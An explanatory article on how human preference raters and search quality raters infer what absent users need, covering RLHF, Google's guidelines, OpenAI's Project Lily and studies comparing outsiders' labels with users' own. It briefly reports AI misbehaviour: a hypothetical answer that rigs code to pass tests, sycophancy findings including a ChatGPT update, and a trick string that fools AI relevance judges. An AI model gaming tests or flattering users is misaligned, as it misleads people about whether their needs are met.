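# How preference raters and data annotators decide what AI users need

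## From a user's question to a rater's judgement

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people to compare answers to the same prompt (the text a user types) and mark the better one. Research papers call these raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers as well. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to train the assistant towards the kind of answer that raters choose, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rater usually did not write the prompt and never meets the person who did, so each label involves a guess about what that person needed.

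The method exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A program cannot check the tone of a condolence letter the way it can check a sum. People also struggle to define quality in such cases, but they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives this as a core reason the labels work so well.

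### One prompt through the pipeline

The best-known public description of the process is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which covers InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. The paper includes some invented prompts modelled on real ones, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

A customer types a prompt into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice warns that the company may train on what people enter. A model drafts four to nine answers. A rater reads the prompt, tries to infer what the customer intended, and ranks the answers from best to worst, or skips the prompt if the task is very unclear. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

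The comparisons, from about 33,000 prompts, train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, and training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers. The assistant, already trained on sample answers that raters wrote by hand, then answers about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. No rater takes part in this last stage, but a rater's earlier guess about one stranger's career has a small effect on how the reward model scores answers to everybody's prompts.

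As Lambert points out, a preference label shows only that the rater chose one answer over the others on the screen, all of which may be wrong. Some developers also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but still reduced each judgement to a win or loss before training the reward model.

### The people in between

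The person with the career problem never meets anyone who handles the prompt. The developer, in this case OpenAI, pays for the judgements, and staffing firms find people to make them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the rating guidelines, which tell raters how to judge, and answered raters' questions about awkward cases in a shared chat room.

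The trade has since grown more formal. Lambert says a small contract is worth about $500,000 and has the vendor deliver labels in weekly batches over roughly six weeks. The buyer and vendor agree on the instructions in advance, and Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people outside the lab normally don't see them.

Even "the user" may be two people, since some of OpenAI's customers were building products for others to use. The raters could not see where an answer would appear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT is aligned to the preferences of their raters and, because they wrote the raters' instructions, to their own preferences. Customers shaped the model through the prompts they happened to send.

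### Where preference labels stand in 2026

Little of the 2022 recipe survives unchanged. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, judge that the shape of such recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. (Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers worked together on open models at the research institute Ai2.)

Much of the effort has moved to tasks that a program can check. If a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the program compares the answer with 77 and awards the point if they match. If it asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, somebody has to judge whether the answer is clear and complete. Lambert draws this contrast in *Lecture 5* but warns that it is rarely so clear in practice, because current training mixes several kinds of reward. These include rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a single answer. Developers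 also use AI judges, language models that rate answers in place of a person, largely because they cost less. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent.

Leading AI labs do not disclose how much human preference data still goes into their assistants. In a June 2026 conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert thought that some was likely still used, guessed that synthetic data had a much bigger role, and added that reward models were no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers was less sure that the field had moved on for good reasons and suspected that fashion was partly responsible. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional RLHF stage and gained a lot from it. Lambert also reports that leading labs still treat human preference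 data as a competitive advantage.

So the raters' share of training has probably shrunk, though probably least for questions whose answers no program can check, such as those about career advice. AI judges don't eliminate raters' guesses about what users need, because developers still need human labels to check the judges against.

### Request, preference and need

A rater could try to guess whether an answer does what the user asked for, whether the user would say they prefer it, or whether it serves the user. Here, "user need" means the last of these.

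A case from Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its assistant should behave, shows how these come apart. A user types "edit my code so the tests don't fail". Suppose the assistant drafts three answers:

- Answer A makes the code recognise the tests and return whatever they expect. The tests pass, and the request is met to the letter.
- Answer B repairs the fault and cheerfully tells the user that the code is ready to ship.
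- Answer C makes the same repair and warns of a second fault that the tests do not cover, so the user cannot ship tonight.

A tired user might well prefer B, but C serves them best if they want a working program. A rater who sees only the typed sentence has to decide how much to infer beyond what it says.

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws finer distinctions, separating a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, and their interest or well-being. Each addresses a fault in the one before. Instructions fail when the machine takes them literally, as in the story of King Midas. Intentions can rest on false information. Revealed preferences include wishes for things that harm the person, perhaps through ignorance or addiction, and people may have adapted their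 preferences to having little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises these problems: preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Ouyang and colleagues, who cite Gabriel's distinctions, settled on inferred intention "for simplicity".

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to flatter and agree, suggest that what users prefer can differ from what they need. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered a conflict with another person and received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies. Those who received sycophantic replies rated the model higher on quality and trust, and said they were more likely to return to it. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% when the chat was hypothetical and by 10% when it was live. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction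 feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system and then picked one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to report that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to report that their choice gave the most useful advice.

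These results show that people preferred something with a downside. They don't show what those people needed, because the researchers used willingness to make up as a stand-in for need, and someone who was in the right may have had nothing to repair. More generally, deciding what someone needs takes an argument rather than a recorded click, and whoever makes that argument may override the person concerned. Gabriel concedes that correcting people's preferences requires a filter that observation alone can't supply. Anthropic's list of what Claude should attend to includes both the user's long-term wellbeing and their right to make decisions within their own life.

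### First-party and third-party labels

A first-party label is a judgement by the person who had the need, while a third-party label is someone else's judgement on that person's behalf. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) uses the terms for feelings expressed in online posts, where the writer of a post supplies the first-party label and outsiders try to match it. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collects both kinds for the same conversations. The users scored each dialogue when it ended, and three outside annotators were later instructed to score it as if they were the users.

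Nearly all the InstructGPT labels were third-party. Anthropic's early data collection was a hybrid in which the rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies, so the same person asked the question and judged the answer. But the rater asked because the job required it, and the reply didn't affect the rater's own life. Lambert lists it as an open question whether one person should do both, since people who judge replies to their own messages may reward agreement.

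First-party labels also vary over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Ten people are a small sample, but inconsistency of this size would limit how often any outside rater could match a person's recorded choices. Someone who favours an answer with probability *p* makes the same choice twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.739 when *p* is about 0.85. Leaving ties aside, a rater who always named the answer a person usually favours would therefore match that person's recorded choice at most about 85% of the time for strong preferences and about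 71% for slight ones.

A rating from the user who asked the question shows only what that person liked. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signal for a ChatGPT update. It later concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic.

### Agreement beyond chance

Most studies of raters report how often two of them agree, and the raw percentage flatters them. Two people who flipped coins would agree on about half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

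κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs and each picks the first answer half the time. By chance alone, they would both pick the first answer on 25 pairs and both pick the second on another 25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to complete agreement. The 73 is realistic, since the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

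Kappa should be reported with the raw percentage of agreement, because it depends on how often raters choose each answer as well as on how often they agree. If both picked the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement would rise to 0.68, and the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should act on a preference it remembers, two annotators checked 400 situations. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. On whether the preference was still valid, both answered yes every time. Chance agreement was therefore 1, which left kappa undefined because the formula divides by zero.

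Neither number measures accuracy, because two raters can agree and both be wrong. For example, both may assume that someone asking about their career wants cheering up when that person is trying to decide whether to resign. Detecting this error takes a first-party label or other evidence about the person who asked.

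## How a rater works out what an absent user needs

Unlike most AI developers, Google publishes the instructions it gives to raters. Its manual for the people who score its search results is one of the fullest public accounts of how a rater should work out what a stranger needs. About 16,000 people do this work, all on contract, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. A closer parallel to the rating of AI assistants is Project Lily, an OpenAI programme in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The news site 404 Media reported on leaked documents from the programme in September 2026.

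### Google's search raters

To work out what a user needs, a rater starts with the query, the words the user typed into the search box. The January 2025 edition of Google's rater manual, *General Guidelines*, has one part on understanding what searchers need and another on scoring results against those needs. A separate part covers page quality, which is how well a web page achieves its own purpose. A rater can judge this without knowing anything about the searcher. A public health page on seasonal flu can be excellent but useless to someone looking for a pharmacy that gives flu jabs.

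To judge whether a result is useful, the rater has to decide what kind of thing the searcher was after. Google distinguishes four types of intent:

- Know: the person wants information. A subtype, Know Simple, covers questions with a short factual answer, such as the height of a mountain.
- Do: the person wants to get something done, such as buying a train ticket or downloading a program.
- Website: the person wants a particular site, such as their bank's.
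- Visit in person: the person wants to go somewhere, such as a nearby café.

A query can have more than one purpose. Someone who types the name of a supermarket chain may want its online shop or its nearest branch, and a page on the company's history would serve neither.

Many queries also have several meanings, such as "Mercury", which could be the planet or the metal. Google's raters sort these meanings by how many people probably intend each one. A dominant interpretation is what most people mean, a common one is what many or some mean, and a minor one is what only a few mean. Some queries have no dominant interpretation. Meaning can also depend on the user's location, since "football" is a different sport in Manchester than in Dallas. The manual explains how to read the user location on the task page and has a section on meanings that change over time.

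The rater then scores the result on the Needs Met scale, which has five grades: Fails to Meet, Slightly Meets, Moderately Meets, Highly Meets and Fully Meets. The top grade suits a query with one clear target, such as the name of a bank typed by people who want to log in. Google gives examples of queries for which no result can earn this grade. Broad or ambiguous queries are obvious candidates, because no single page could satisfy everyone who typed them. Google (2023) simplified the grade definitions in November 2023, but described none of that month's changes as a major shift.

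A Needs Met grade is therefore a prediction about a group. The rater only needs to know roughly what people who type "mercury" tend to mean, which is easier than knowing what one particular person meant. Misjudging one searcher does little harm if the estimate for the group is sound.

Google tells raters that harmful, hateful, violent or sexually explicit results are appropriate only when the query's wording makes clear that the person wants them and no other reasonable interpretation exists. So even if most people who typed an ambiguous phrase wanted pornography, explicit results would be inappropriate if some reasonably meant something else. Showing explicit material to someone who didn't want it is a worse mistake than making someone who did want it search again.

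Google says it uses ratings to measure how well its search engine works and to provide examples of helpful and unhelpful results. No single rating moves a page up or down the results, so each rater has a small influence on many searches.

### Representing people in a locale

Google asks its raters to consider the needs of people in their locale, the combination of language and place for which they rate. Raters must know both well, and should tell their employer if they don't. They must apply the cultural standards of the locale and leave out their personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs and political views.

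Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds* reports that in December 2019 Google changed the heading "Raters Must Represent the User" to "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale". The newer requirement is easier to meet, because a rater in Leeds knows something about how people in Britain use the web but nothing about the person behind a query.

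Even so, the rule is hard to follow, because raters learn about their locale largely by living in it. Google says page-quality work requires a rater's own experience as an ordinary web user there, but it also asks raters to leave out their preferences, which are hard to separate from that experience. Suppose a rater gives a recipe page a low score because the recipe comes after a long story about the cook's childhood. The rater may know that most local people find this tiresome, or may dislike it and assume that others do too, and either would feel like knowledge of the locale.

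The manual sometimes specifies whose point of view a rater should take. In the September 2025 edition, Google (2025) tells raters to judge a forum page as a visitor would, rather than as a participant in the discussion. A reply that completely solved the original poster's problem may be too specific to help anyone who finds the page later. Raters of AI assistants face a similar choice, since the prompt came from one person but the label will affect answers to many others.

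### Rating AI Overviews

The same edition added examples of AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes for Google's results page. Marie Haynes (2025), who writes about Google search, counted three, one under Slightly Meets and two under Fails to Meet. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025), they seem to mirror existing examples for featured snippets, which are passages that Google lifts from a web page. The document grew by one page. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025) reports that a Google spokesperson called the update minor and said it did not change the rating guidance.

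Google has its raters judge a machine-written answer by the standard they already apply to links. It also says that a search with many possible meanings needs a diverse set of results, and a page of links for "mercury" can cover the planet, the metal and other meanings. But a written answer has less room. It can cover one meaning, or several if it runs longer. In a chat, the reply can instead be a question about which meaning the person had in mind.

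### Project Lily

A chat prompt usually gives a rater more information than a search query does, but it also requires more of the rater. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes how hundreds of OpenAI contractors review such prompts. A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation. The reviewer then summarizes in writing what they believe the user is asking ChatGPT to do, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers.

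A written summary records the rater's guess about what the user needs, while an ordinary preference label records only which answer the rater preferred. With summaries, a supervisor could see that two raters had scored the same answer differently because they had understood the user differently. The drawback is that a rater who has committed to one reading may judge every answer against it, so that a mistake in the summary affects all the ratings.

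According to one of the instruction guides, an excellent response should first "understand the user's intent" and then help accurately, in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Much of the detailed checking seems to be about style. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's reporting, lists condescension, emojis, sycophancy and excessive "AI-speak" among the faults that reviewers look for. ChatGPT is allowed to write that it found information, but not to claim to know what an experience is like or to begin a sentence with "as a chef". Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy.

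One reviewer called the work, which reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, "very rote" and complained that the instructions keep changing and often conflict. Parts of the job could easily become routine, such as checking an answer for emoji, but deciding what the user wanted requires the reviewer to think about someone who isn't there.

### What reviewers see

Reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt. It outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for and in some cases includes where they may live and other personal context. This can help a great deal. A request to "make this sound better" calls for one kind of edit if the writer has been applying for nursing jobs and another if they have been drafting a wedding speech. But the summary can also mislead, because people change jobs, share accounts and ask questions on behalf of relatives.

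Before a conversation reaches a reviewer, OpenAI runs it through a version of Privacy Filter, a model it built to detect and remove personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter sometimes removes too little or too much, especially in short texts. The guides tell reviewers to escalate any task that still contains personal information. If the filter removes too much, the reviewer may lose the clue that explains the request. For example, if it deleted the name of the place from "What should I take when I visit my mother at ...?", the reviewer could not tell whether the user was going to a hospital or a seaside town.

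Almost any detail that would help a reviewer judge accurately what a user needs, such as the user's job, health or questions from last week, is also one the user may not want a stranger to read. In some of the prompts that Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share the contents, so they probably did not expect a human reader. If they had, they might have left out the details that made their needs clear.

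404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer at first, then pointed to a help page after the story appeared (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). On its help page about consumer data, OpenAI says that authorised staff and outside service providers may access content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It also asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action accusing the company of misleading them about how private their chats are (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

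OpenAI's privacy settings also affect whose needs reviewers consider. By default, the company does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or its developer platform. It does not train on temporary chats either. The remaining content comes mostly from people with personal accounts who left the training setting on. People may opt out because they ask about sensitive subjects, in which case reviewers would see fewer of those questions than ChatGPT receives. InstructGPT's prompts came from the Playground and were skewed differently.

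Companies besides OpenAI also use human review. Anthropic confirmed that it does so for users who have switched the relevant setting on, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users in a notice that people review some saved chats. Later in September, Cox (2026) reported in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* that contractors were also reviewing prompts and images given to Microsoft's Copilot.

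### What the rater doesn't know

Even a reviewer with a whole conversation and a memory summary usually lacks three things that a friend or a doctor would have.

The most obvious thing a rater lacks is knowledge of the user's situation. People leave out whatever seems too familiar to mention, such as how old they are, what they have already tried and how worried they feel. Someone who asks for "a simple dinner for tonight" knows that their flat has no oven and that one guest can't eat nuts. The rater doesn't, so a baked dish with nuts will look like a good answer.

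Raters also don't find out whether an answer helped the user. A rater who approves a bad recipe never learns that the guests left it on their plates, and so may repeat the same mistake for months without getting better at guessing what users need. Later messages in a conversation can show how the user reacted to an earlier answer, but they can't show this for new answers that a model generated for rating. When a rater compares several answers to one prompt, the user probably never saw most of them.

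Finally, the rater can't ask the user what they meant. A shop assistant who hears "I need a charger" can ask which phone it's for, but a rater has to choose an interpretation or, in some projects, skip the task. When raters skip prompts they find unclear, the data loses the examples from which an assistant could learn to handle unclear requests.

Unlike the rater, the assistant can ask the user questions. But for it to learn when to ask, a rater has to judge whether the absent user would have welcomed the question or found it annoying.

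### One prompt, two careful raters

Take an invented prompt: "I keep getting headaches after work. What should I do?" The rater sees two answers.

Answer A offers quick practical fixes: drinking more water, not skipping lunch, taking regular breaks from the screen, raising the monitor to eye level and, if the pain is bad, taking an ordinary painkiller as the packet directs.

Answer B begins with warning signs that call for urgent help: a sudden and very severe headache, or one with confusion, weakness, or a stiff neck and fever. It follows these with questions about how long the headaches have been going on and how often the person takes painkillers for them.

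Two raters, Ana and Ben, have the same instructions and are equally careful. Ana writes in her summary that the user wants relief from headaches brought on by a day's work. She thinks the message sounds calm, the pattern is ordinary, and "What should I do?" is a request for things to do. She chooses Answer A because it gives the person five things to try by tomorrow, while Answer B opens with frightening possibilities that probably don't apply and then leaves the person to work out what to do.

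Ben writes that the user has a recurring symptom and wants to know how to deal with it. He notices the words "keep getting" and that the user hasn't mentioned a screen. The person could work in a kitchen, a nail salon or a garage. They might already be taking painkillers most evenings, which can itself cause headaches. Ben chooses Answer B, which puts questions before advice, because Answer A is written as if the user has a desk job and the cause is harmless.

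Ana summarized the question as a request for remedies, while Ben summarized it as a request for help with a problem whose cause is unknown. Neither rater misread the prompt. They wrote these summaries before comparing the two answers, and their choices followed naturally from them.

Google's method, which is to think about everyone who might have typed the words, helps only up to a point here. Suppose that 98 of every 100 people who send this message have headaches that A would ease, and that the other two have something that B would catch. Write *g* for the amount by which A serves each of the 98 better than B does, and *h* for the amount by which B serves each of the two better than A does. Then B is the better answer for the group as a whole when

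2*h* > 98*g*, or *h* > 49*g*.

Ben might well accept this and still choose B, because he thinks catching a serious illness is worth far more than 49 times the convenience of getting tips immediately. Ana might reply that B would catch very few such cases, since someone with a sudden, terrible headache would be unlikely to describe it this way. They may also disagree about how many people need B. If ten in 100 did, the threshold would fall from 49 to 9. The screen doesn't show how common each need is or how much each mistake matters, so each rater assumes both figures, usually without noticing.

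The locale rule would not settle the matter either, because Ana and Ben could live in the same street and still disagree about what their neighbours would want from an answer. Locale does affect which answer is more useful. People can easily act on a list of warning signs where seeing a doctor is free and quick, but where a visit costs a week's wages, the list may cause a lot of worry and home remedies are more useful.

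A few facts about the user could help Ana and Ben agree. If a memory summary showed that the person had spent the past month asking about spreadsheets, Ben might start to favour A. If it showed questions about running engines in a closed workshop, Ana would probably want neither answer, because carbon monoxide can cause headaches and neither answer mentions it. Answer A would also be useless to someone who had already tried everything in it, however sensible it looked.

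Both raters might have preferred a third answer that gave two or three remedies, briefly covered when to see a doctor, and ended with a question. A plain comparison doesn't let them record this, so the developer receives only one vote for A and one for B. In a written critique like those Project Lily collects, Ana could write that B needed some practical advice, and Ben could write that A assumed a desk job. The developer would then know why they disagreed, but still not which of them had understood the person with the headaches.

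## How well outside raters match the person who asked

Ana and Ben couldn't settle which of them was right by arguing, because only the person with the headaches knows. To measure how well outsiders guess, someone has to collect a first-party label and compare the outsider's label with it. Search researchers have done this for decades, and others have since studied spoken assistants, chatbots and social media posts. The results range from almost no relationship to fairly close agreement.

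### Judges who did not write the question

To test a search engine, researchers build a test collection, which consists of topics, documents and labels recording which documents are relevant to which topic. Ideally the person who wrote a topic also labels the documents, since that person knows what they meant. Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, investigated whether somebody else would do. Their gold judges had written the topics and were experts in the task. Their silver judges were experts who had not written the topics, and their bronze judges were neither experts nor topic writers. (More generally, a gold label is any judgement that researchers treat as correct and use to check others.)

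The three groups often disagreed about individual documents. But when the researchers used each group's labels to score whole search systems, the scores and rankings changed only a little. They concluded that gold judges were preferable but that bronze judges might be able to replace the others, though comparisons between systems would need some caution.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated this kind of test on a newer collection from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Eight academics, two per topic, relabelled documents from the 2019 Deep Learning track using four relevance grades. They saw only a short query, with no description of what the person wanted. The overlap between the documents they considered relevant and those the original judges did was 0.15, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in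 three earlier studies where judges had descriptions.

Even so, the search systems ranked in nearly the same order under the new labels as under the old ones. The rank correlation was 0.897, which means about 95% of all pairs of systems kept their order. The academics had not typed the queries either, so this result shows that one outsider can often replace another, but not whether either was right.

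Some systems fell sharply under the new labels, especially some that used closed large language models or had learned from them. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning against one set of labels had fitted systems to the original judges' reading of the queries. They also scored the human judges as if the judges were search systems, and found that the best systems' scores had become hard to tell apart from the humans'. A system that scores higher still might only have learned one group's opinions.

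### Random error and shared bias

Judges who are often wrong about single results can still identify the better system, provided that their mistakes are random. Suppose searchers prefer engine A's result to engine B's for 60% of queries. Outside raters match the searcher on only 70% of pairs, and their mistakes are as likely to favour one engine as the other. They will prefer A for

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

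of queries. The raters get three pairs in ten wrong and A still wins. Its lead over an even split has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, so the developer needs about six times as many labels to detect it, but with enough labels it will show.

Now suppose that the raters make no random mistakes but all misunderstand the same kind of query. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of navigational queries, where the searcher wants to reach a particular site and the raters don't realise it. Let a quarter of queries be navigational. Searchers prefer A for 90% of these and for half of the rest, so they still prefer A for 60% overall:

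0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6

The raters judge the other queries exactly as the searchers do, but on navigational queries they always choose the result that the searcher liked less. They therefore prefer A for

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4

of queries, and B wins. Hiring ten times as many raters would only make the developer more confident in the wrong engine.

The biased raters match searchers on 75% of pairs, compared with 70% for the random raters. A developer therefore can't judge from the agreement rate whether the labels are safe to use, because that depends on which pairs the raters get wrong. Checking the biased raters against each other wouldn't help either, since they would agree perfectly.

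### Searchers' own labels at Bing

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, relied for years on crowd workers to label its results. The standard way to improve such labels is to study real searchers, write guidelines based on what they want, and train workers to follow them. Thomas and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, measured how well several groups of labellers predicted what searchers had preferred. Their results are dated because the AI model involved was GPT-4, but their study is still the largest described here that compares outsiders' labels with searchers' own.

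The first-party labels came from Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal searches, and from members of the public who sent feedback. These people judged results at or near the time they needed them, while looking at the full results page, and tagged at least two results per query as good, neutral or bad. This produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other, in about ten languages and from about fifty countries. Labellers got a pair right if they gave the searcher's preferred result the higher score.

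| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
| Employees | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

Thomas and colleagues report only relative accuracy, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how often any group matched the searcher. If typical crowd workers were right on 60% of pairs and the gains are proportional, employees would have been right on about 74% and GPT-4 on about 77%. If the crowd workers were right on 70%, those figures would be about 87% and 90%.

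The gap between typical and best crowd workers is much wider than the gap between employees and GPT-4. Microsoft had recruited and trained its best crowd workers for this kind of task and supervised them closely, so people can evidently get much better at predicting what strangers want, or at least employers can find people who are better at it.

Microsoft helped GPT-4 by testing different prompts and choosing the one that produced labels closest to the searchers' own, whereas crowd workers had to learn about searchers through guidelines. The descriptions of each searcher's need in the test data also helped. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the model's labels would be less accurate for ordinary queries, which come without a description.

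Still, when Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking system on these labels and changed nothing else, relevance improved as much in one step as it normally would in about six months. More labels from crowd workers might not have achieved this if the workers shared some misunderstandings.

In a separate experiment on 3,000 documents from an older TREC collection, the researchers tested how much the model's labels depended on the wording of its instructions. The gold labels came from trained assessors who had also written the topics. The researchers reworded their best prompt 42 times without meaning to change the task. Cohen's kappa between the model and the assessors ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and it wasn't obvious from the wordings which would do well. One of the better prompts replaced "not relevant, should never be shown for this query" with "no match" and made similar changes elsewhere.

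Larger changes to the prompt mattered more, with kappa ranging from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 combinations of optional features. Asking the model to score topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while adding a short description of the need raised it by only 0.01. Thomas and colleagues cite kappas of 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers on documents from the same collection, and calculate 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors on another collection. GPT-4 with a good prompt therefore agreed with the topic writers about as well as people did, but a developer who tried only one prompt could have concluded that it was worse than people, as good, or better.

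Later work has found weaknesses that average agreement can hide. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues devised "gullibility" tests for AI labellers. The paper's subtitle, "best café near me; this paper is perfectly relevant", illustrates the kind of trick they had in mind. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports Clarke and Dietz's criticism that AI labels align poorly with human ones for the best search systems, which developers most need to tell apart.

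Pinterest also uses these labels commercially. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes using them to measure changes in relevance during live experiments, and notes that most research in the area checks AI labels against human labellers. A model that copies those labellers perfectly will score full marks even if they misunderstand searchers. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Microsoft's comparison with the searchers themselves.

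### Satisfaction with a conversation

Conversations give an outsider more information than a query does, but also more to misjudge. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) had 51 people at a university bring their own questions to a simulated AI search assistant. One of 25 people played the assistant, searching the web and typing replies. Users rated their satisfaction with each exchange and with the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Nine outsiders, in groups of three, then read the transcripts and rated them from the user's point of view.

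The outside raters' median rating for a whole conversation matched the user's only 33% of the time, partly because people found it hard to separate "satisfied" from "highly satisfied". With those two grades merged, the ratings matched 62% of the time for whole conversations and 68% for single exchanges. When two outside raters agreed and the third did not, the user's rating matched the third's in 37% of conversations, so a majority vote often discarded the more accurate rating.

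Chu and colleagues then tried to improve the outsiders' ratings. Those who had disagreed looked at the conversations again, saw one another's ratings, and then met to discuss them. Their agreement on whole conversations, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, rose from −0.13, slightly worse than chance, to 0.96. But they got no better at telling which of two conversations the same user had preferred. Their success rate either stayed at about 71% or fell from 77% to 72%, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

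The revisions did help somewhat for single exchanges. With the top two grades merged, the success rate rose from 80% to 85% after two rounds, before any discussion. Looking again may have corrected careless mistakes in judging one reply, while the users' view of a whole conversation depended on things the outsiders could not learn by rereading it.

The researchers examined 33 conversations in which users' and outsiders' ratings differed by at least two grades. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied. Eight of those users thought the replies were too short to be useful and three thought they were too long, making length the most common explanation. Two complained that the assistant had been slow to reply, a delay that people reading a finished transcript don't experience. Eight gave no reason. Because the outsiders mostly erred by missing dissatisfaction, adding more outsiders would not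 cancel out the errors.

A study of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had much better results. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, gave eight users goals to achieve and had them rate the assistant's responses from 1 to 5. Three annotators rated 950 of the same responses, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.76 with the users'. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Unlike kappa, it ignores a rater who is always one point too generous.)

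The annotators had several advantages over someone rating a chatbot's answers. They knew what counted as success, since a request to cancel an appointment either works or doesn't. They listened to the original audio. They could also hear what the user did next, which helped show whether the request had succeeded, and were told to notice if the user sounded frustrated or repeated the request.

How well annotators matched users also depended on what they rated, even when the annotators and conversations were of the same kind. Bodigutla and colleagues tested an older scheme, in which annotators rated the quality of the interaction so far rather than each response separately. Those ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with users' ratings, and the annotators barely agreed with one another.

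Outsiders seem to have more trouble matching users' ratings in open-ended chat. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, people talked to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 about either an emotional experience or an encyclopedia topic, such as the piano. They rated how much they liked the conversation, and three outsiders rated it too. The correlation between the user's rating and the outsiders' average was 0.35 for encyclopedia topics and 0.14 for emotional experiences. With about 50 conversations of each kind, 0.14 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One user, who was excited about moving out west, rated the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders' average was 3.67.

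That user had still given the system full marks for consistency, so the transcript probably read well. For encyclopedia topics, outsiders' consistency ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with users' liking, slightly higher than outsiders' direct judgments of liking. The sample is too small to establish a real difference, but if the difference held up, raters might do better to report what they can see in a conversation than to imagine how the user felt about it.

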